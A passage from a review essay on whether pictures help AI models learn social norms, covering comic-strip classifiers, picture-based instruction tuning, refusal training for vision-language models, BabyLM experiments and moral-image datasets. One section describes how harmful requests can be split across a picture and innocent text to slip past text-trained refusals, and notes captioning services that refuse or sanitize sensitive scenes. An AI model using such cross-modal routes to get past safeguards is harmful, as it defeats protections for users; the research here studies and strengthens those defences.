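Both groups of children did the task successfully, which suggests that many of the drawings show good or bad conduct without words. But their task was easier than the classifiers' because they saw both panels together and had to pick the worse one. The researchers also excluded four other participants who couldn't reach 70% accuracy.

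A control with mismatched pictures would also have helped. The researchers could have shuffled the drawings before training the same dual encoder, so that the caption about the camera came with, say, a drawing of a bus stop. If this version had also got 119 panels right, the drawings' content could not have been the reason for that score. A second control could have shuffled drawings only among panels with the same label, so that each Goofus caption came with a drawing of Goofus in a different scene. If this version had done as well as the one trained on the true pairs, the gain would have come from something all Goofus drawings share, such as his face or scowl.

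The dual encoder is also larger than the models it is compared with, since it contains two pretrained networks instead of one. Combining two networks often improves accuracy even when both receive the same input, because they make partly different mistakes. A dual encoder with two text networks would have shown how much of the gain comes from combining networks alone.

The way the researchers split the panels into training and test sets could also affect the comparison. They do not report keeping both halves of a strip in the same set, so a Goofus panel may have been in the training set and its Gallant counterpart in the test set. Such overlap usually inflates accuracy, but here it might lower it, because the counterpart shows a similar scene with the opposite label, and a classifier that had memorized the scene would mislabel the counterpart. The effect could also differ between drawings,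 which may repeat the same kitchen or classroom, and captions, which may share only a few words.

Another problem is that the text classifiers received only the captions. The researchers had collected written scene descriptions for the drawings but did not train a classifier to judge normativity from captions and descriptions together. Even a solid gain could therefore have come from facts the captions left out, such as the crutches at the salad bar.

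### A text classifier that did much better

The researchers also trained text classifiers on 832 of the corpus's 1,387 texts and tested them on the remaining 555. BERT reached 94.1%, more than 17 points above the dual encoder. At first sight, a few hundred extra captions seem to help far more than all the drawings.

But the two figures come from different test sets, and the larger set includes texts that have no drawing in the corpus. The balance of labels also differs. By recalculation, 278 of the 555 texts were normative, so always guessing the more common label would score 50.1% on them and 58.7% on the 155 panels. The larger test was harder in this respect, which makes the high score more puzzling.

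The amount of training material can't explain much of the gap. The 2019 version of *Learning Norms from Stories* reports 90.8% for BERT after training on about 693 sentences, only slightly more than the 617 panels that the 2025 comparison probably used. Positive or negative wording doesn't explain the high scores either, since a ready-made sentiment classifier matched only 62.5% of the strip's labels. The drawings' captions may be less explicit than the other texts, or the training may have gone less well. The researchers take the 94.1% as further evidence of the corpus's quality and do not explain why the same kind of model scored 21 points lower on the drawings' captions.

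A weak text classifier leaves more errors for the drawings to correct. If BERT also reached 94% on the 155 captions, the drawings could correct its answers on only nine or ten panels. A simple check would be to train BERT on all the texts outside the 155 test panels, test it on those panels' captions, and then add the drawings.

### Naming the principle at stake

The group also trained models to name the principle that a panel illustrates, such as politeness or cleanliness. In 2022, they used this task to make a comparison much closer to the critical one, which is between a picture and a full description of it.

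For that study, Al Nahian and colleagues asked crowd workers to name each panel's principle in their own words, without telling them which boy it showed. The researchers dropped panels whose annotators disagreed with the strip's label, which reduced 900 annotations to 772 panels, and sorted the answers into 13 principles. One model received the caption and a written description of the scene, and was told whether the principle was kept or broken. The other received the same information plus the drawing.

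Adding the drawings did not improve accuracy. With 13 principles, the text-only model named the right one for 32.3% of the test panels and the model with drawings for 27.1%. After the researchers merged similar principles into eight, the figures were 34.8% and 33.6%. Recalculated as counts, these are 50 and 42 correct answers with 13 principles, and 54 and 52 with eight. The difference with 13 principles would be significant in McNemar's test only if the drawings corrected at most two of the text-only model's errors, so it is weak evidence that the drawings reduced accuracy. There was no clear pattern across principles. On cleanliness, which one might expect to be easy to see, the model with drawings did slightly worse with 13 principles and better with eight.

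The drawings added nothing once the facts were in the text, which fits the view that drawings help mainly by supplying facts. But the task was so unreliable that it might have hidden a real benefit. Always answering "friendliness" would have been right for 17.4% of the panels with 13 principles. People did worse than the models. Given the caption and the description of one example per principle, they chose the expected answer first only 13.9% of the time. None of the 25 people who ranked principles for the cleanliness example put cleanliness first. Many panels illustrate several principles, so the "right" answer was partly arbitrary.

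For the 2025 corpus, the researchers addressed this by allowing two right answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the two most fitting principles for each panel from a fixed list, based on the scene description, the caption and whether the act was good or bad. Annotators checked 100 panels and accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of them and both in 61%.

This time the researchers trained only text classifiers, with and without the scene descriptions. Under the strict rule, which accepts only the principle that GPT-4o ranked first, the classifier with descriptions scored 52.3% and the one without them scored 52.9%, a difference of one answer across 155 test panels. Under the relaxed rule, which accepts either principle, both scored 74.8%. The descriptions brought no improvement even though GPT-4o had used them to choose the labels, which should have favoured the classifier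 that also received them.

The researchers suspect that the descriptions contain too much irrelevant detail. An example in *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, a University of Kentucky slide deck about the project, makes this plausible. The description mentions a boy on the phone, a ball in his hand, a green vase and two blue rugs. GPT-4o's explanation of the principle depends on the boy saying that he doesn't mind changing his plans with a friend. The vase and rugs are irrelevant to that explanation, and a drawing of the room would contain them too.

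## Training experiments that compare the same kind of data with and without pictures

The comic-strip experiment lacked the simple control of training the same network on the same text without the pictures. Researchers have run this control, or something close to it, on other material. One group tuned language models on instructions about pictures and then gave them written ethics questions. Others trained models to refuse harmful requests, or trained small models from scratch to see whether pictures help them learn language. None of this training was about everyday social norms, but the experiments are much larger than the comic-strip one, and their controls help show where an apparent benefit comes from.

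### Picture-based instructions and written ethics questions

In 2023, when developers were just starting to attach vision encoders to open language models, Tu, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Sight Beyond Text* that training a model this way could improve its answers to written ethics questions. They tested six models from the LLaMA family (Meta's open language models and other groups' versions of them), all with 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

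The researchers gave each language model a vision encoder and a connector to link the two. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained the connector and the language model together on 80,000 picture-based instructions consisting of conversations about a picture, detailed descriptions and reasoning problems. For the written tests, they removed the encoder and the connector so that they could compare each language model on text alone before and after this training.

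One of these tests was ETHICS, a collection of written cases about basic moral concepts. Most of its questions have two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. In the table, "full tuning" means training could change every parameter of the language model, while "low-rank tuning" froze those parameters and trained a small number of added ones.

| Model | Already tuned on instructions? | ETHICS before | After full tuning | After low-rank tuning |
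|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | No | 45.8% | 65.4% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | Yes | 58.5% | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 50.4% | 59.1% | not reported |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 66.6% | 60.4% | not reported |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | No | 45.6% | 58.1% | 45.7% |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | Yes | 44.0% | 46.8% | 44.0% |

LLaMA2 gained 19.6 points after training on picture-based instructions that had no special focus on human values. It overtook LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had tuned with more than a million human annotations.

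As a control, Tu and colleagues trained models on the same instructions without the pictures. These models did almost as well. Across three model variants and three sets of questions, the pictures added 2.5 percentage points on average, so most of the improvement came from the text. That average combines ETHICS with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the pictures' contribution to the ethics score alone may be larger or smaller. Tu and colleagues call the gain modest but stress that it was consistent across models, tuning methods and tasks.

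Even 2.5 points may overstate how much the model learned from the pictures. A question about a picture often makes little sense without it, so a text-only model trained on such questions has to learn answers that nothing in its input supports. This could encourage it to make things up, which would lower its TruthfulQA score in particular. The pictures may have helped mainly by preventing this problem. Scene descriptions would have prevented it too, but the experiment didn't test them.

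The models also probably learned little about ethics from the words. LLaMA2 scored below chance before training, which suggests that it had trouble with the form of the questions, whatever it knew about their content. Of the three types of instruction, conversations helped most on ETHICS. With 20,000 of them, LLaMA2 gained about 15 points, while LLaMA2-chat, which had already learned to converse, gained about 3. If the training mostly taught the models how to answer questions, we would expect the one with less practice to gain more.

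Vicuna is LLaMA 7B after text-only tuning on 125,000 conversations. That tuning raised the ETHICS score from 50.4% to 66.6%, nearly twice the gain that LLaMA got from the picture-based instructions. Further training on those instructions lowered Vicuna's score to 60.4%, close to LLaMA's score after the same training. LLaMA2 and LLaMA2-chat also ended with nearly equal scores. In the 7-billion-parameter models, full tuning seems to have largely overwritten the effects of earlier tuning.

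The same full tuning damaged other skills. LLaMA's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, dropped from 75.1% to 47.5%. It would be odd for a model to get better at judging moral cases while getting much worse at answering yes-or-no questions about a short text. A change in how it chooses between two answers could explain both results.

Some of the figures don't fit this explanation. LLaMA2-chat gained 6.7 points from full tuning even though it had already been trained to follow instructions, and OpenAlpaca scored no better than chance after its earlier instruction tuning. Putting a few solved ethics questions in the untuned LLaMA2's prompt would test the explanation. If its score rose to around 65%, that would mean the training had mostly taught it the format.

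*Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) describes a similar effect in a model with 1 billion parameters. Adding picture-based instructions during training improved the model's results on written tasks, which the researchers attributed to a better understanding of question answering. When they trained the model from scratch on varying shares of captioned pictures, it did slightly better with none than with any.

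*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) offers a rough test of whether pictures by themselves improve written answers. If they do, a model that relies on them more during training should improve more. The researchers trained two vision-language models on examples in which the picture contributed most to the answer, and the models' written skills barely changed. On TruthfulQA, one model's score went from 45.86% to 46.01% and the other's from 46.53% to 46.42%. The researchers ran these tests to check that their method did no harm, and they did not test ethics.

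By contrast, *See the Text* (2025) found an advantage for training on images. It fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5-VL model on instructions rendered as images of text. On five plain-text tests, this model improved more than a copy trained on the same kind of instructions as ordinary text. So training through the vision encoder can help a model with written tasks. But the images showed only words, so the benefit can't have come from seeing a scene. *A failure of Imagination* also reports that vision-language models fail to use the visual information they hold for text, though further training can help.

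### Teaching models to refuse harmful requests

Researchers have compared training on text alone with training on text paired with pictures most directly in safety training, where a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Adding a vision encoder to a model lets people put part of a harmful request in a picture. Developers can collect harmful pictures and requests, along with good answers, to train the model on, but this is expensive.

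Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether text would be enough. Their method, textual unlearning, makes a harmful answer less probable, makes a refusal more probable and keeps answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model. Training minimizes

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is small when the harmful answer is probable, $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is small when the refusal is probable, and $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ measures how far the model has drifted on ordinary questions. In the text-only and the paired versions alike, the researchers trained the language model and froze the encoder and connector. Any difference between the versions therefore has to come from the training material.

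Text-only unlearning reduced harmful answers more than unlearning with text paired with pictures, even on requests that included pictures. On one such test, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 75.7% of the time before unlearning, 7.5% after text-only unlearning and 28.5% after paired unlearning. Text-only training took 2.2 hours and paired training took 14.7 hours on the same hardware.

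However, the two versions used different requests. The text came from a broad collection of harmful questions, while the pictures came from a small set, all of one type. When Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a more varied set of pictures and requests, the rate of harmful answers fell to 7.9%, about the same as with text. They conclude that covering many kinds of harm matters much more than including pictures. This is a sensible reading of their results, but it means they did not isolate the effect of the pictures.

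A model can also give few harmful answers because it no longer works properly. Chakraborty and colleagues found that textual unlearning left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary picture questions unchanged. But *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with other training data, and the resulting model scored almost perfectly on older safety tests but zero on two tests of general ability, because it kept repeating itself.

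### How the text gave the pictures away

Hu and colleagues wanted to know why text-only training worked so well on requests with pictures. They first confirmed the result with several training methods. After simple text-only fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 gave safe answers 95.8%, 96.4% and 99.6% of the time on three existing tests. The best method that trained on paired pictures and text achieved 97.1%, 96.6% and 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher on average.

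They attributed this to leakage, meaning that the written request in the older tests usually repeated whatever was dangerous about the picture. For example, a picture of a gambling scene came with a question that mentioned an online gambling site. A model could refuse such a request without using the picture.

To measure leakage, they had an AI judge $J$ label each request as safe or unsafe, once from the text $T$ together with the image $I$ and once from the text alone. An unsafe pair leaks if the judge also calls the text alone unsafe. Over $N$ pairs, they computed

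$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(T_i, I_i) = \text{unsafe}\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(T_i, I_i) = J(T_i) = \text{unsafe}\big].$$

$R_1$ is the share of pairs that are unsafe, and $R_2$ is the share that are unsafe and also leak, so a small difference between them means that nearly all the unsafe pairs leak. On four older tests, the difference was between 0.27 and 0.91 percentage points. On one of them, the judge called 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and the text was enough for 54.4% of all pairs.

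A weakness of this measurement is that a judge that makes little use of pictures would find leakage everywhere. Hu and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o as the judge, and the difference grew to almost 5 points on one test and about 4 on two others. The first judge had slightly overstated the problem, but the diagnosis holds up, because at least 92% of the unsafe pairs on each test still leaked.

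The researchers then built their own test, VLSBench, with 2,241 pairs of pictures and text in which the text is harmless by itself. A language model wrote dangerous requests and matching picture descriptions, and GPT-4o reworded the requests to remove any sign of the danger. For example, one request is about getting fast results with "this equipment", and only the picture shows that the equipment is drugs and syringes. The pictures came from existing collections or an image generator. GPT-4o removed pairs that were mismatched or safe, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

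On this test, paired training had a clear advantage. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or gives an adequate warning.

| Model and method | Safe answers before training | After text-only training | After paired training | Same examples in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, fine-tuning | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, preference training | 6.6% | 14.0% | 27.0% | Yes |
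| LLaVA-1.5 13B, fine-tuning | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% | No |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, fine-tuning | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% | No |

The second row is the most informative. Preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more probable. Hu and colleagues used the same 30,000 examples with and without their pictures, so the 13-point gap is due to removing the pictures. Text-only training on these examples also scored two to seven points lower on the three older tests. The near tie on those tests therefore depended partly on giving the text-only model better-suited text.

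The gap doesn't show that presenting the scenes as pictures mattered, because none of the seven training methods that Hu and colleagues compared replaced the pictures with written descriptions. The text-only model's training data therefore left out what the pictures showed. Some of the requests presumably needed their picture to make sense, and without it a model may have to learn to refuse a question that looks innocent.

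Text-only fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the three models, by 54 points, and fine-tuning on text paired with pictures raised it by 65. The two training sets used different examples, so the 11-point difference can't be attributed to pictures alone. Still, the text-only gain is large for a test designed to make text insufficient. A model that already interprets images well may need little more than training to be cautious.

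Another result supports this. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised the untrained LLaVA-1.5 7B from 6.6% to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs, while the best training method reached only 35.5% on the whole test. The untrained model could evidently recognize many of the dangers but wasn't acting on them.

The model may instead have become wary of everything. Because VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, a model that always gives a warning would score 100%. In a check on 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL gave safe answers 16.0% of the time with the pictures and 29.5% without them. The text was harmless by design, so some "safe" answers don't show that the model spotted a danger. Contrast pairs would help, such as the same question about "this equipment" asked once with a picture of syringes and once with a picture of a food mixer, because the model would have to tell them apart.

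### How far refusals bear on social norms

Safety training is closer to norm-following than a test such as ETHICS is, in that the model refuses a request without being asked for its opinion of it. But the rule it covers is narrow. The model must not help with serious harm, and it can comply by doing nothing. Offering a seat to an elderly passenger requires noticing an opportunity and acting on it, so a model that refused everything would fail.

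Recognizing a breach of social norms also takes different visual knowledge from recognizing a dangerous object. A syringe or a gun is a warning sign almost wherever it appears, but pushing into a line looks much like standing in it unless the picture shows who was there first. Paired training might teach more about such arrangements of people than about dangerous objects, or it might teach less if the vision encoder doesn't distinguish the arrangements well. The refusal experiments don't show which is true.

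The lesson about leakage still applies. If a test's captions reveal the violation, as "He pushes in front of an old woman" does, text-only training should do about as well as paired training, even if pictures help when the captions are neutral.

Norms taught in text may also fail to carry over to pictures. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave three vision-language models 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, blood and cigarettes, or machine-written captions of the same pictures, and asked them to describe the harmful content. For guns, Qwen-VL-Chat refused or otherwise avoided a harmful answer in 86.9% of cases when given a caption, but in 5.7% when given a picture. The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers traced the difference to the layers of the language model where refusals begin. They found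 that the numbers representing a picture in those layers are too different from those representing its caption to trigger the same response.

This seems to contradict the success of textual unlearning. The order of training may partly explain the difference. These models had learned to refuse before their developers attached the vision encoder, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues trained the language model afterwards. The measure is also harsh, because describing a photograph of a cigarette isn't really misconduct. Still, the gap is too large to assume that a model will automatically apply a rule learned from text to pictures. The same researchers also found a remedy that needs no safety training on pictures. While training the model to process pictures, they use related texts to bring its representation of each picture closer to that of the corresponding words.

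### Small models that learn language with pictures

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, more than a child encounters by age 13. Because the models start untrained, they can show whether pictures help a model learn from text, with no earlier training to affect the result. In 2024 the organizers added a multimodal track for models that also train on pictures. They supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with 2.9 million pictures. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organizers' own.

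The best model with pictures also did worse on written tasks than the top text-only model, averaging 65.2% compared with 75.7%. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of pictures, because the models had different designs and far more teams worked on the text-only tracks.

*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, 2025) compared two models of the same design that started from the same random parameters. One trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus captioned pictures. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the text-only model's best score was 74.82%, and the best score of the one also trained on captioned pictures was 73.84%.

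The paired model did clearly better on two tests that depend more on meaning. One requires models to track what happens to objects in a story. The other, EWoK, tests knowledge of the world, including social relations, and is the closest of these tests to norms. But Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the captions may explain the lead, since many of them are small narratives about a scene. EWoK is also very hard for models this small. In the 2024 contest, most entries scored near 50%, about what guessing would score, and the best reached 58.4%.

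*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. It kept the total at 100 million words by replacing half of the ordinary text with captions. In a standard model, replacing the text and adding pictures lowered the score on BLiMP, a grammar test, from 75.2% to 71.4%. This comparison alone doesn't show that the pictures caused the drop, because the text changed too.

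They then trained a second type of model, which passes its input through the same layers four times, on the same mixture of text and captions but without the pictures. It scored 5.7 points lower than after training on ordinary text. Adding the pictures raised its score by 1.85 points. The change in text therefore accounts for more than the whole loss seen with pictures, and the pictures, if anything, helped. Besides adding captions, the researchers had kept only the first half of the ordinary text. This cut raised the share of transcripts of talk with and by children in that text from 28% to 57%, and removed film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

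The recovery is uncertain. Hotta and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starts, and the 95% confidence interval for the pictures' effect runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4. Their models, like those of Takmaz and colleagues, received each picture as a single list of numbers, which can hold little detail about things such as who is standing next to whom.

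*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) most cleanly separates the effect of pictures from that of text, because it used pictures only to set a model's starting point and left the training text unchanged. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, which is normally random at first. For words that label something in a picture, Bylinina cut out the labelled regions, ran them through a vision encoder and averaged the results to get the starting numbers. The numbers for "banana" therefore began as a summary of what bananas look like. The model then trained on the same 10 million words as an otherwise identical model with a random start.

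Across nine versions of the experiment, the visual start improved knowledge of object properties by an average of 1.3 points, with a gain in every version. It had no consistent effect on grammar or on EWoK as a whole. Within EWoK, the gains were mostly in areas such as number and quantity, with no gain in social knowledge.

This result fits the view that pictures teach what things look like and do little for judgments about people, but it is weak evidence that pictures of conduct don't help teach norms. Bylinina's images were cut-outs of labelled things, and an average over thousands of pictures of bananas or chairs contains nothing about behaviour. Abstract words were also much less likely to be initialised from images, and many of the words that matter for norms, such as "fair" or "rude", are abstract. Bylinina calls the multimodal track, which might have tested richer pictures under the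 same conditions, "now abandoned".

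## Training on pictures with moral labels

Researchers have also trained models on pictures of moral conduct, such as a soldier hugging a child or people waiting in a queue. Two studies trained comparable models on pictures and on words, with opposite results. In one, models trained on photographs predicted people's moral ratings much better than models trained on short machine-written captions. In the other, a model trained on descriptions beat one trained on pictures on a test of everyday norms. The quality of the descriptions and the kinds of question on the test explain much of the difference. Only one study measured how a model behaved, and it did not train a model on text alone for comparison.

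### Predicting how people rate a photograph

*Visual moral inference and communication* (Zhu, Ramezani and Xu, 2025) uses the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people rated from 1 (blameworthy) to 5 (praiseworthy). Participants also rated how closely each photograph relates to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Some photographs show conduct, while others show things like the wreckage after an explosion.

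The researchers relied on CLIP, a pair of encoders that trained on 400 million captioned pictures until a picture and its caption produced similar lists of numbers. They ran each photograph through the picture encoder and its caption through the text encoder, and left both encoders unchanged. They then fitted a simple linear model to each kind of input. If $x_i$ is the list of numbers for item $i$ and $y_i$ is its average human rating, the model finds the weights $w$ that minimize

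$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights. They fitted the weights on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the rest.

Averaged over the six ratings, the best caption model accounted for 43% of the variation in people's answers, and the colour photographs accounted for 63%. Adding captions to the photographs improved the result by only half a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that text alone can't capture people's finer moral judgments of pictures, and that combined models do better. The results strongly support the first conclusion for captions of this kind, but support the second much less, because the combined model's lead is tiny and reported without a margin of error, and the photographs alone did slightly better on fairness.

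The captions were probably poor. Microsoft's Azure AI generated them, and the researchers don't mention having anyone check them. Apart from very common words, all 2,941 captions contain only 1,579 different words, which suggests that many were short and generic. Captioning software can also do especially badly on scenes of bad conduct. Zhu and colleagues also tried Google's Vertex AI, but it refused to describe some of the sensitive photographs. Azure may have toned down its descriptions of such scenes, though the study offers no evidence either way.

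The design also favours the photographs in two ways. The ratings used as the answer key came from people who had looked at the photographs, so any detail that influenced them was in the picture but might not have been in the caption. And because the software wrote each caption from the photograph, the caption could at best make some facts about the scene easier to use, without adding any.

The gap between 43% and 63% therefore measures how much a short caption loses. To find out whether the visual form itself matters, the researchers would have needed full descriptions of the scenes. These would be hard to write, because few written accounts of a scene list its colours, and removing colour from the photographs lowered the variation explained from 63% to 59%. The researchers suggest that colour works as a moral cue, as it seems to for people. If so, the model may have partly learned the mood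 of a photograph rather than what anyone in it is doing.

### Adding moral labels to captioned pictures

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, retrained CLIP's encoders, which Zhu and colleagues left unchanged, to place items with similar moral content close together. Their training data came from 15,000 captioned pictures. Of these, 2,401 were photographs from the Socio-Moral Image Database, with labels based on the human ratings. The rest came from two general picture collections and were labelled by a classifier trained on the rated photographs. Each picture was labelled as showing a virtue, a vice or neither for each of the five moral concerns.

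The researchers measured how much moral content two items share by comparing their sets of labels, $M_i$ and $M_j$:

$$m_{ij} = 2\,\frac{|M_i \cap M_j|}{|M_i \cup M_j|} - 1.$$

The value $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels of picture $i$ and caption $j$ are identical and −1 if they have nothing in common. Training kept CLIP's usual goal of matching each picture to its own caption and added the goal of making the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$ agree with $m_{ij}$.

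In the test, the model received one item and ranked others by their similarity to it. It scored well if items with the same moral label came near the top.

| Training | Finding pictures from a picture | Finding captions from a caption | Finding captions from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond CLIP's own | 42.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Captioned pictures, no moral labels | 43.0 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| Captioned pictures with moral labels | 65.5 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
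| The same, plus altered copies of the pictures | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 |

The model learned very little about moral similarity from morally charged pictures until the researchers added labels. This fits the view that a picture shows what happened, but the moral judgment must come from elsewhere. In another version, the researchers used the labels only to swap pictures and captions between items with the same moral content, and even this indirect use raised the score for finding pictures to 53.8. In one example, the original CLIP was given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake and returned other black-and-white photographs, while the retrained model returned scenes such as people working together.

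Condez and colleagues did not train a version on the captions and labels alone, so their results don't show whether the pictures were necessary. The score for finding captions from a caption rose by about 20 points when they added labels and altered copies, and a text-only version might have improved as much.

Pictures scored higher than captions throughout, and the researchers suggest that moral cues may be more explicit in images. But they gave each caption the labels of its picture, whatever the caption said. If a photograph shows someone threatening a man on a chair, and the caption reads "a man sitting on a chair", the caption still counts as an example of harm. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch. They did choose a model called MoonDream2B to write the captions because most others either refuse to describe morally negative scenes or sanitize them.

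The labels have problems too. Eleven people judged 200 pictures to check the classifier. It agreed moderately with the majority on care (kappa 0.45), but hardly better than chance on authority (kappa 0.02). The people also disagreed a good deal with one another. A more useful dataset for comparing pictures and words might look like *MM-SCALE* (2026), in which people rate how acceptable an act is in a pictured setting and record whether the text, the picture or both decided their answer.

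### Training on written cases to judge pictures

In 2022, hardly any pictures came with general moral labels. Jeong, Park and colleagues thought a large, consistent collection would be hard to build, so in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) they tried using only written examples to teach an AI system to judge pictures. They used more than 13,000 cases from the ETHICS dataset, such as "I punched my friend", each labelled by whether the act was clearly wrong.

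CLIP, which has a text encoder $f_t$ and a picture encoder $f_v$, made this possible. The researchers froze both encoders and trained a small classifier $h$ on encoded sentences, computing $h(f_t(\text{sentence}))$. They then applied it to pictures without further training, computing $h(f_v(\text{picture}))$. If the two encoders place a photograph of a punch near a sentence about a punch, the classifier should label both as wrong.

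The classifiers were right on 74% to 79% of written cases, depending on which version of CLIP they used. Their results varied much more on pictures. For a collection of sexual and pornographic images, the score was 0.84 with one version of CLIP and 0.24 with the other two. All three had trained on the same sentences, so the difference must come from how well each version's pair of encoders connected the words to the images.

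Even the better scores are hard to interpret. The researchers used an F-measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of immoral pictures that raise an alarm). In its usual form, this is

$$F = \frac{1}{\alpha/P + (1-\alpha)/R},$$

and they set $\alpha = 0.2$ so that missing an immoral picture would cost more than a false alarm. On a collection with 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent videos, the best version scored 0.81. A classifier that called everything immoral would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.83. If the researchers used the whole collection and this standard formula, their classifier did no better than one that objects to everything.

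Jeong and colleagues concluded from a separate study with 172 people that the classifier's outputs fit human intuition. But most of the picture sets were about violence or sex, where the subject alone suggests that something is wrong. The researchers' own collection of 2,172 images is broader and includes cheating in exams and smoking near others. Still, none of these collections contains contrast pairs, such as a picture of someone copying a neighbour's exam answers and another of someone only looking up at the clock.

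The study shows that a model can judge some pictures after learning about morality only from text, much as Gu and colleagues found for tasks unrelated to norms. It doesn't show what paired training would have added, because the researchers didn't try it. The more recent *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the transfer from words to pictures, because it found that existing models' moral choices shift when a case comes as a caption and shift further when it comes as an image.

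### The same everyday cases as descriptions and as pictures

Han and colleagues came closest to making the critical comparison between pictures and scene descriptions. For their 2023 test, NormLens, five people judged each of about 2,200 acts in pictured settings and explained their judgments. Other workers then checked the explanations, and the researchers discarded judgments whose explanation made no sense. All the remaining judgments agreed in 934 cases, with 187 acts judged wrong, 350 okay and 397 impossible.

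The training material was much cheaper to make because nobody had to label it by hand. The researchers took 30,000 descriptions from existing picture collections and had ChatGPT write three acts for each: one wrong, one acceptable and one unrelated to the scene. For people posing with a cake, for example, eating the whole cake alone is wrong, eating it together is acceptable, and going hiking is unrelated. This produced 90,000 acts with verdicts and explanations.

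Han and colleagues then fine-tuned some models to judge the acts from descriptions and others to judge them from the pictures. The most comparable pair is Vicuna-13B and a version of LLaVA built on it. In the test, Vicuna received captions generated by BLIP-2, another vision-language model, and LLaVA received the pictures. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the unanimous human verdicts.

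| Model and input | Wrong acts | Okay acts | Impossible acts | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with captions, before | 18.7% | 99.1% | 8.3% | 42.1% |
| Vicuna with captions, after | 35.3% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA with pictures, before | 3.2% | 98.6% | 1.0% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA with pictures, after | 34.8% | 92.3% | 21.9% | 49.7% |

The last column gives the three verdicts equal weight, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. Han and colleagues list 42.5% for always answering "impossible", but that figure is plain accuracy, so it can't be fairly compared with the models' averages.

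The model that used descriptions scored six points higher on average. Its whole lead came from impossible acts, such as hiking in a living room, and recognizing that an act is impossible doesn't require knowing social norms. On wrong acts, the two models' results differed by at most one case. On okay acts, LLaVA, the model trained on pictures, scored 28 points higher, so it would have won if the test had included only acts that people considered wrong or okay.

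A likely reason is that the training used unrelated acts as examples of impossible ones. A model that works from a caption may learn to answer "impossible" whenever an act involves something the caption doesn't mention. BLIP-2's brief captions leave out a lot, so a model trained on them would correctly label many impossible acts but also label many acceptable ones "impossible". LLaVA may have differed because it had more information about the scene, or because it remained more likely to answer "okay". The published figures don't show which wrong answers each model gave, so they aren't enough to test these explanations.

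People were split between two verdicts on 1,049 cases, and either verdict counted as correct. Vicuna scored 77.5% on these cases and LLaVA scored 77.6%. Random guessing would score 66.6%.

The experiment was unlikely to show an advantage for pictures, because ChatGPT based its verdicts on the descriptions alone. If a picture showed a "No food" sign that its description left out, ChatGPT could still label eating there acceptable, and LLaVA would be trained to ignore the sign. Testing whether such details help would require verdicts from people who had seen the pictures. The two models also differed in more than their training material. LLaVA's developers had already trained it on pictures, and the researchers used different batch sizes for the two models. They also tested each model only in the format it had trained on, so the results don't show whether training on pictures improves verdicts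 on written cases.

Han and colleagues tested how much the quality of the descriptions mattered. When they gave the untuned ChatGPT the original descriptions instead of BLIP-2's captions, it recognized 80.2% of wrong acts, up from 71.1%, but it did worse on the other two kinds, and its average fell by about three points. This doesn't mean that better descriptions are useless, because ChatGPT had itself picked out the test cases as wrong. With exact descriptions, it may have mostly repeated its earlier judgments, including the mistaken ones.

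Using a stronger language model helped more than any of this training. The best fine-tuned model reached 58.0%, while the untuned GPT-4 reached 74.7%. So in 2023, weak reasoning limited these models at least as much as a lack of norm examples did. These models are now old, and the balance may differ for models that handle both pictures and reasoning well.

### Following a norm that nobody mentions

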